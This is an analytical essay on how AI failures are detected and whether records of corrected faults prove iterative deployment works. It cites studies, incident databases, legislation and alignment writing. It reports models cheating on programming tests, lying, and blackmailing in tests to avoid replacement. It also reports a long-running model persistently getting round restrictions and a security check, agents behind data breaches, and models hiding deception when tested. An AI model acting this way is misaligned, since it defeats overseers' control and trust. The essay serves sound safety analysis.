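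Disease researchers mostly worry about the first kind of error. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* explains that severe cases are more likely to be notified. Too much overlap between lists makes the estimated total too small and reporting look more complete than it is. In France, the hospital doctors who record a disease are often also responsible for notifying it, so the same person may put a patient on both lists. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can test whether two of them depend on each other, but only one study in that review had used three.

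An AI developer would also have to decide what counts as the same failure. If users report problems in their own conversations while auditors write their own test questions, no individual wrong answer can appear on both lists. The developer could match *kinds* of failure instead, but common kinds turn up on both lists, so the estimate would again be too low. A better method would be to have experts thoroughly check a random sample of real conversations, if users accept that strangers might read what they wrote. A random sample is as likely to include a hidden failure as a conspicuous one, so the overlap with user reports depends much less on how easy a failure is to see.

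### How a failure gets into an AI incident database

The public AI Incident Database holds more than 1,600 reports that people have submitted from news, industry and academic sources. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to search international news, has more than 17,000 incidents. Both figures come from *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The tenfold difference probably reflects how the two projects collect cases more than how much harm AI does.

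The OECD's broad definition of an incident, as Ezell and colleagues quote it, covers direct and indirect harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and allows for a "series of events". A slow loss of skill among doctors might well qualify if it injured patients. But journalists need an event that happened on a particular day, and preferably someone to interview. Relying on news therefore excludes much more than the definition does, especially cumulative effects and errors that nobody has spotted.

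RealHarm, the collection of harmful conversations that Le Jeune and colleagues drew partly from the AI Incident Database, has stricter entry rules. It includes only text conversations with credible public evidence of what the system wrote, and it considers harm to the organisation that deployed the system. By that standard, 87% of the harm was damage to reputation, and financial loss was the main harm in only two cases. A failure that never becomes public can't damage a reputation, so the high share partly reflects the entry rules. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they can't see incidents companies keep private. Harm to a user who quietly acted on bad advice would not count unless it also embarrassed the company or cost it money.

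On social media, people can describe harm without getting a journalist interested first. Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, used a language model to classify 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it marked 575,000 as about harm from AI. In a check of 50 marked posts, about 30% were not about such harm, so the real number is probably closer to 400,000. Routine frustration was the most common category, at 45% of the marked posts, followed by false or inaccurate output at 16% and psychological distress at 14%. In RealHarm, the most common category was misinformation.

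Some of the posts came from people whose complaints product feedback would never capture. Delivery drivers complained about pay set by algorithms, job applicants about automated interviews, and victims about faked nude pictures of themselves. All of them knew or believed that AI was involved. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing.

To see what was missing, the team compared its categories with 24 risks that MIT researchers had compiled from expert literature. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the risks, partly covered 8 and left out 3, including concentration of power. People sometimes posted about such subjects, but too rarely for them to form a category. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so harm to an elderly person who speaks no English is unlikely to appear.

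Rowe and colleagues claim that their method cuts detection time from months to days. Their best example is grief over AI companions that a company has changed or withdrawn. Posts about this surged within days when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. But OpenAI briefly brought the model back because of the backlash, so it evidently knew about the problem without anyone's analysis. The study doesn't test whether the method would have found a harm that nobody had heard of.

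The choice of forums may also make the growth in complaints look steeper than it was. The team chose the 1,000 forums with the largest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then looked back over 18 months. This method could have left out forums that were full of complaints in early 2025 but had since gone quiet.

### Looking without waiting for a complaint

A developer can have a model read conversations and report only summaries of groups of them, so its staff don't see what any one person wrote. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, made the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations possible. This approach can find failures that users like, because it doesn't depend on their feedback. Its main limitation is that it lacks information outside the conversation, such as the correct dose, the sister's side of the quarrel or what the user did afterwards.

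Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to one transcript at a time. They argue that small distortions can compound over years and leave people in situations that don't reflect what they value, but single transcripts can't show this. OpenAI's three-month study of heavy users suggests that a developer can follow accounts over time, though doing so reduces users' privacy somewhat further.

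False alarms are the practical obstacle to using a model to find rare harms. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge conversations, it flagged 60 of the 68 harmful ones and 3 of the 68 versions that the team had rewritten to be harmless. Suppose the model reads a million conversations, and one in 1,000 is harmful. At those rates it would flag about 880 harmful conversations and 44,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in fifty would be right. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to recognize as harmless than rewritten harmful ones, and newer models may do better, but someone would still have to check the flags.

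Long trials with a comparison group remain the best way to measure a cumulative effect, but they are slow and would almost certainly miss a rare action.

Outside auditors can find patterns that no individual could see. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A woman whom a program misclassified would have seen one mistake, if she saw the result at all. The European broadcasters' study of news answers was also an audit. Like most audits, it described products that had changed by the time people read about them. Auditors also tend to find only the problems they decided to test for, and they often need the developer's permission to see internal records.

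Outsiders need somewhere to report problems. Some lorries have a phone number on the back so that other drivers can complain, and agents could likewise carry a verifiable name and a contact address. An open channel like this may be easy to create, but running it properly means reading the messages, and curl's flood of worthless bug reports shows how much work that can be.

### What the law makes developers report

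The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed the rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the code required companies to analyse an incident's root cause, but that the EU had not yet explained how.

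Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The office must also give the public a way to report incidents. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours.

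California's definition is narrow. It includes injuries from a model that has escaped its developer's control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars of damage. It would probably not cover an AI system deleting pages from a wiki for six weeks, a wrong dose that hurts one patient, or a small rise in loneliness among millions of people.

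These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have made OpenAI send its message about two weeks earlier, but it would not have shortened the 54 days it took to find the intrusion. Such a limit also gives developers a slight reason not to search their records, since they can't be late in reporting what they haven't found. A regulator could waive some penalties for developers that come forward, as the American aviation scheme does for pilots. It could also require developers to search, for instance by checking a fixed share of their agents' records every week.

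### Which channel can find which harm

The delays in this table are rough, and they describe harms that somebody did eventually find.

| Channel | Low-salience errors | Failures users like | Non-user harm | Cumulative effects | Rare high-stakes actions | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings and complaints | Few | No, and ratings may rise | No | No | Afterwards, if a user is present | Hours to days |
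| Public posts | Few | Mostly after regret | If the person suspects AI | As personal stories | Afterwards | Days to weeks |
| Incident databases | If someone else exposes them | Extreme cases | If the press reports it | Hardly | Afterwards | Weeks to months |
| Analysis of conversations and agents' records | If a model can spot them | Yes | Only what the record contains | If the developer follows accounts over time | Near misses too | Minutes to months |
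| Long trials | If experts check the answers | Yes | Seldom | Yes | No | Months to years |
| Outside audits | Yes | If auditors test for them | Yes, if they include those affected | Hardly | Some, in simulation | Months |
| Reporting routes for outsiders | Some | Some, from relatives | Yes, if they can trace it | Hardly | Afterwards | Days to months |
| Legal duties | Only if serious and known | Only if serious and known | Only if serious and known | Hardly | Yes, once known | Up to 15 days after discovery |

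A developer that already collects ratings gains most from adding a method that catches errors ratings miss. Reading Reddit is quick and costs little, but users who don't notice a wrong date won't post about it either. If a system gets one in ten dates wrong, experts who check 200 random dates should find about 20 errors, even if no user has complained.

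## Does a record of corrected failures show that iteration works?

Some developers cite a list of the faults they have found and corrected, called a visible-failure record, as evidence that iteration works. Critics reply that the list would look much the same if iteration worked only on the failures people can see. Even a developer that never checks a random sample of its system's answers will have a long list of corrected faults.

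### The case for trusting the record

AI systems in public use have failed many times, often in ways that nobody predicted. Developers found and corrected the failures, and none was a catastrophe, even though the systems became far more capable over the same years. Similarly, people trust aircraft because engineers have learned from past failures, although nobody has proved that a plane can't crash. By this reasoning, a method that has worked for so many unexpected failures deserves some trust for the next one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if progress is gradual, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

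OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a detailed example. The company allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got through. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several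 weeks.

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, describes a similar recovery at Anthropic, where he works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In early 2025, when models cheated on programming tests, lied, and in test scenarios blackmailed people to avoid being replaced, he was nervous enough to write an internal memo. His main measure is an automated audit, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Scores improved from the Claude models of May 2025 to Sonnet 4.5 in September, and again to Opus 4.5 in November. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell to practically zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, after some fairly simple additions to training.

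This is better evidence than a fall in complaints, because an audit doesn't depend on users objecting. But Leike calls the audit very imperfect and says that researchers are still in "easy mode", since they can read and understand what current models do. He is also judging his employer's work, and OpenAI is judging its own.

### What a falling count can hide

A record of corrections contains only failures that somebody noticed. Those also tend to be the ones developers can fix, because they need examples to study and a way to tell whether a fix worked. If the unnoticed failures do much of the harm, anyone judging by the record will overestimate how much safer the system has become.

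Take a system with two types of error, garbled tables and wrong dates, each of which causes 1,000 failures a month. People notice 60% of the garbled tables and 3% of the wrong dates. Every month the team works on whichever type people noticed more, and halves it:

| After | Garbled tables | Wrong dates | Noticed failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 630 | 2,000 |
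| Round 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 330 | 1,500 |
| Round 2 | 250 | 1,000 | 180 | 1,250 |
| Round 3 | 125 | 1,000 | 105 | 1,125 |
| Round 4 | 62.5 | 1,000 | 67.5 | 1,062.5 |

Noticed failures fall by 89%, but total failures fall by only 47%. The team did competent work and its chart of noticed failures is accurate, but anyone who reads the chart as a measure of all failures will think the system improved much more than it did.

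Total harm depends on how much damage each failure does. If a wrong date does five times as much damage as a garbled table, harm falls by only 16%. If it does a fifth as much, harm falls by 78%, close to what the chart suggests.

The size of the hidden harm is therefore the weakest premise, because nobody can assess failures that haven't been found. These failures might be mostly trivial, since serious harm often attracts attention, but the drug studies give little reason to count on this. Hospital doctors left most of the serious reactions unreported too.

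Noticing an error and fixing it are also less closely linked than the example implies. Lawyers and developers have known about invented court citations since 2023, yet the rate rose again in a later ChatGPT model. And a hidden error may be easy to fix once somebody finds it. If all the wrong dates came from one outdated table, an engineer could correct them in an afternoon.

A record can also be out of date on the day it is written. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026, the same day it traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. It had apparently not yet discovered the Medicare intrusion of 18 June. Those agents were running in training and evaluation, so OpenAI's claim about the redeployed model may still be true. But the post would have misled a reader who took it as a summary of how OpenAI's agents were behaving that summer.

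### Two explanations for the same record

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much the record should persuade anyone. Compare two explanations: that iteration fixes both kinds of error, and that it fixes only the visible kind. Then:

new odds = old odds × P(record if it fixes both) / P(record if it fixes only the visible kind)

If the record is equally likely under both explanations, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who started at 50–50 should still be at 50–50 after a thousand corrected failures.

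The record does count against a third explanation, that corrections don't work at all. Suppose each of the three explanations starts with a one-in-three chance, and the record had a 90% chance of arising under either of the first two and a 10% chance if corrections were useless. The probability that corrections are useless then drops to about 5%, and the other two rise to about 47% each. An optimist is therefore right to be more confident that iteration fixes everything, but the record gives equal support to the critic's view that it fixes only what people see.

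The two explanations predict different numbers. If the team's work had halved both types of error every month, noticed failures would have fallen to about 39, not 67.5. But nobody knows in advance how fast the count should fall, so a manager would be happy with either figure. Sorting the reports by type would help more, because reports of wrong dates stay at 30 a month throughout, which is odd if the corrections are working generally. But the team would have to recognise that the 30 scattered complaints belong together.

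The record is consistent with both explanations, but experts might be able to tell which is right by spending a few days checking a random sample of answers. Suppose the failures occur among 100,000 answers, and the experts examine 1,000 of them after four rounds. They should find about one failure if iteration has worked on both types, and about 11 if it has worked only on the visible one, provided that they can spot a wrong date.

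Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, describes a harder version of the problem, in which the system responds to being checked. He imagines that developers change how they train a model and then find fewer cases of deception. "But that's just a statement about what we're noticing," he writes. The model may have become more honest, but it may also have become a better liar or learned to lie only when it is unlikely to get caught. He compares this to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and looked unusually clean while officials were disqualifying his rivals for doping. An investigation exposed his doping more than five years after his last win.

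A random check of answers would not tell these explanations apart if the model behaved well whenever it suspected a check. Leike offers some evidence that such behaviour isn't the main reason for Anthropic's improved scores. His team found and removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more alert to being tested. The finished model was less alert to tests and also misbehaved less, whereas it should have misbehaved more if concealment explained the scores. His best guess is that awareness of tests has some effect, but a small one compared with the real progress. He doesn't claim to know whether the same holds for other companies' models.

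### Corrections that hide the problem

In the example of tables and dates, the hidden failures don't multiply, but John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes how corrections could produce more of them. In its example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also find they can stop the program from reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but customers have as much trouble as before. Nobody has to plan this, because the executive rewards whatever lowers the count.

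Counts of noticed failures can be very misleading. If every correction to the garbled tables only replaced a visible failure with one as hard to notice as a wrong date, noticed failures would still fall by 85% in four rounds, from 630 to about 96. The system would be failing 2,000 times a month, the same as at the start.

Real corrections must include some that fix the problem and some that only make it less visible. Wentworth calls training on human feedback uniquely terrible among approaches to alignment because it actively makes problems less visible, though he allows that it will probably fix some of them in the short term. The experimental evidence that it hides problems is weaker than his wording suggests. The experiments on training for approval, which relied on truncated stories or simulated users, make the mechanism believable but don't show what share of real corrections hide the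 problem instead of fixing it.

Wentworth also worries about dangers that nobody thinks to look for. His example is someone who asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works as promised and the plans spread around the world, but no one has asked whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb. More user feedback would never prompt anyone to ask, because every user is satisfied.

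Wentworth argues that asking another AI system what to worry about doesn't help people who can't judge its answer. In Wentworth's example, a medieval lord watches an enemy mix a strange powder. One adviser tells him that it will explode, and another that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them. Hiring an expert doesn't solve the problem, because he would need some expertise to tell a good expert from a bad one.

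Lighting a pinch of the powder would be a rather good test for the lord, although Wentworth thinks experimenting is a dubious decision because the lord would be following a recipe he doesn't understand from an adviser he can't trust. A pinch is much less dangerous than a barrel and still shows what the barrel would do, and iteration works when small trials have both properties. A small trial of the generator would have come out well without revealing the danger. One machine in one garage is harmless, and the danger appears only when many people have the plans.

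Under the heading "Does This Prove Too Much?", Wentworth answers the objection that large organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He agrees that they do, but says humanity survived because people in the twentieth century found it hard to wipe out the species. This narrows his disagreement with OpenAI. He also says that iterative design works well in most technical fields, and a long list of corrected chatbot faults does not surprise him. He doubts that we can learn much from the list about systems so powerful that a single hidden fault could be fatal.

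He concludes that people probably survive if iteration is enough, so those who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it isn't. This advice doesn't depend on those cases being likely, but it is good only if people can make progress on them without much trial and error.

### When the measure parts from the goal

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from goals that trial and error can reach. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to use this method to help Bob find out whether he *ought* to vote for Alice, because no quick result shows which conversation served him well. Similarly, a police force can measure reported crime much more easily than actual crime, and it can lower the reported figure by discouraging people from reporting.

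Christiano thinks machine learning makes this worse because it can search through vast numbers of strategies for ones that raise the score. He expects people to notice when a measure has gone wrong, improve it and add restrictions, and he expects this to work for a while. Eventually, though, the systems become too complicated for people to correct by reasoning about them, so correction too comes to depend on trial and error, again aimed at something easy to measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

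Christiano therefore also predicts a long record of successful corrections, at least in the early years, so optimists can't use that record as evidence against his account. This also makes his account hard to test, since the early years would look the same whether he is right or wrong.

The second half of the essay is about systems that come to seek influence. Christiano reasons that such a system would do well in training, because doing well is a good way to gain influence. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce one. He adds that people may not respond without a clear warning, and that if they are good at stopping small failures early, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

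On this point, events have turned out better than he feared. The breaches of summer 2026 were medium-sized by most standards, and they came after developers had spent years correcting thousands of smaller faults. Correcting small failures evidently hasn't removed the larger warnings so far. It still could if developers get better at catching small failures but not at removing the causes of large ones.

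Christiano has argued elsewhere that researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from trial and error in the laboratory, and that the greater danger is institutional, because nothing forces a developer to solve the problem before building the next system.

### Allegations without limit

An obvious objection is that anyone can allege unseen failures. Whether or not a developer finds faults, a critic can say that some remain hidden. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against people who predict that AI will destroy humanity. Their main target is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they say lacks the evidence its title calls for. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world.

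The complaint is fair when a critic won't name any test. It doesn't apply to a claim that an assistant often gets dates wrong, because anyone can check a sample of its answers. The European broadcasters and the researchers who searched for drug reactions made claims about unseen failures and then counted them. Critics of iteration should likewise name a kind of failure, explain why the current feedback channel misses it, and suggest a way to look for it.

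But the optimistic argument can be just as hard to disprove. If a developer counts every failure it finds as proof that the method works, and every month without a failure as proof that the system is safe, no record could count against iteration. Here too, the developer could fix this by stating in advance what an independent check would have to find for it to conclude that iteration was missing too much.

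*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) shows that a worried researcher can revise a risk estimate in response to evidence. In early 2024, Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave a 5–10% chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce a catastrophic problem. After two more years of larger models, he lowered this to 1–5%.

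His other worries have changed less. Hubinger thinks developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, in which misbehaving models wrote out their bad reasoning in readable form, hid little, and revealed their faults in invented scenarios. He expects developers to succeed if alignment only means training away faults like these. He compares that task to building a steam engine, but thinks the real one may be closer to the Apollo programme. The record so far does little to rule out that possibility.

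A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* disputes this. The commenter argues that earlier pessimists expected an intelligent machine to pursue its goal ruthlessly, but today's models behave much more like people, so the record does bear on the hard part. This seems right about theories that predicted ruthlessness by now, which have lost some credibility. But Hubinger worries most that ruthlessness will come with training on long projects in the real world, and that theory had hardly been tested when he wrote.

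OpenAI's long-running model, which came later, is closer to such a test, and both sides can cite it as evidence. Persistence did make the model more willing to break rules, much as one would expect from Hubinger's argument. But the company noticed, and in one case the model had openly explained, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round a security check. That was another failure that was easy to notice, and the record still contains very few that were hard to notice.

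### Late discoveries, quiet fixes and imperfect tests

Defenders of iteration can point out that many failures in the hidden classes, such as the Medicare intrusion, eventually came to light. The same happens in the simple example if the team continues. After a fifth round, people notice about 19 garbled tables and 30 wrong dates a month. Wrong dates now top the list, so the team finally halves them in the sixth round.

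This is a point in favour of iteration, since fixing the obvious faults makes the less obvious ones stand out. But it depends on the obvious faults eventually running out. If each month's update introduces more than 25 new garbled tables, people will always notice more bad tables than bad dates, and the team will never reach the dates. AI developers release new models every few months, and each brings new visible faults. Errors that nobody notices would stay at the bottom of the list in any case.

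Most of the late discoveries also came from log searches, outside researchers, audits and courts. A developer can count these as iteration in a broad sense, but they aren't evidence that more ratings would have revealed the same failures.

The record may also understate how much iteration has fixed, because developers fix many faults without announcing them, often before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates in tests, according to Leike, and Anthropic removed most of this deception before release. If the team in the example had quietly fixed another 5,000 failures before launch, the total would have fallen from 7,000 to 1,062.5, or by 85%, which is close to the 89% on its chart.

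So a critic can't assume that the record makes the developer look better than it should. Quiet fixes add to the failures corrected and unseen failures add to those that remain, but an outsider doesn't know how many there are of either. Users still encounter the 1,000 wrong dates, however many other faults the team fixed before release. And a fault that testers catch before release is evidence for testing, which would have caught it even if the developer didn't believe in learning from deployment.

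OpenAI monitors models in use mainly because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do. The company's long-running model is a good example. If developers relied on laboratory tests alone, as a critic might want, they would replace one incomplete source of evidence with another.

Critics object to how widely a developer releases a model before the developer has learned what it needs to know. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, says that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has fully dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". That description doesn't fit the long-running model, which OpenAI kept inside the company, monitored and paused. Its success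 supports small, closely watched releases, and didn't depend on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from millions of people.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's new systems may differ a great deal from the old ones. If they do, the record of the old systems is weaker evidence about the new ones. A developer could meet this objection by releasing smaller changes, but the GPT-4o episode suggests that users may not notice flattery that increases a little at a time.

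### Learning from failures made on purpose

Researchers can study hidden failures without waiting for them to surface. Hubinger recommends more work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. Because the researchers know what is wrong with the model, they can tell whether a method of finding or fixing the flaw has worked, even when an ordinary user wouldn't notice the flaw. But a planted flaw may not resemble one that arose by itself, and it may be easier to find.

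In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) asks how far careful trial and error of this sort could go. He imagines a capable AI system that mostly lets people correct it and shut it down, and a very cautious team trying to make it accept correction in every situation. Harms thinks the project is reckless and would probably fail. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether anyone can *know* that it would fail.

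Harms compares the team to a teacher who wants to know whether a student understands algebra. The student could get a few answers right by cheating or by memorizing rules, so the teacher sets harder questions, leaves the room, and asks for an explanation in words. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding, though not proof. Wentworth replies that this approach mostly fails in practice. He says people who measure something easy in place of something hard tend to misunderstand how the two are related, so much that they may not even revise their beliefs in the right direction. He would ignore the easy measure altogether.

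Medicine has examples of both misleading and reliable measures. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. In the late 1980s, a large trial found that some of these drugs increased deaths. Blood pressure, by contrast, has turned out to be a good guide to stroke risk. Doctors learned which sign to trust by checking both against the outcome they cared about, whether patients lived. An easy measure is useful once someone has checked it this way, and model organisms allow a version of that check for AI.

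Harms asked whether other fields make progress despite problems just as bad. Wentworth thinks most don't. Those that do have some way of escaping the difficulty, such as a market in which a fair share of customers can recognise a bad product. That condition holds for garbled tables, but not for invented case law sold to people without lawyers or flattery that customers take for honest advice.

Harms also puts rough numbers on his hopes. He gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the project, 50% for deception, and 70% for confusion about what the team is really aiming at. If these are independent, the chance of escaping all three is

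0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

He presents this as thinking aloud. Assuming independence probably makes the result too low, because a team careful enough to catch deception is also more likely to notice a jump in ability. If the dangers overlapped as much as possible, the chance of success would be 30%. Either way, he expects iteration to fail in the most demanding case, even though he defends it and has thought hard about its weak points. The record of corrected chatbot faults barely affects his estimate.

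### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle which of two explanations is right, whoever sets the default makes the decision. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, praised most of the company's 2025 statement but objected that it seemed to set up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern. Without that evidence, the company would by default keep shipping, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

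A company that waits for proof before acting will respond promptly to the failures that ratings already catch, and late to all the others. Evidence of a garbled table appears within the hour, but evidence of a slow harm or a rare disaster becomes overwhelming only after the damage is done.

Brundage disputed OpenAI's explanation of its caution over GPT-2 in 2019, not iterative deployment itself. The company later attributed that caution to its old belief that general intelligence would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that this belief played no part. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered entirely consistent with the company's current philosophy.

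The GPT-2 case has the same flaw as the larger record. OpenAI eventually released the model, and no disaster followed. This outcome is consistent with both pointless caution and caution that gave people time to prepare. Anyone who concludes from it that OpenAI could safely have released everything at once is assuming that the caution was pointless.

It makes more sense to let the burden of proof depend on what a failure would cost than to require developers to prove every system safe before anyone uses it. That requirement would stop nearly all releases, including many that do a lot of good. Suppose a release would benefit the public by $50 million. If the worst plausible failure would cost $100 million, the release is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of that failure is below 50%, and a hundred similar releases without such a failure are ample evidence that it is. If the worst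 failure would cost $10 billion, the chance has to be below 0.5%. By the rule of three, the chance could still be as high as 3% after the same hundred releases, so the developer would need about 600 comparable releases without such a failure before the record alone could justify going ahead.
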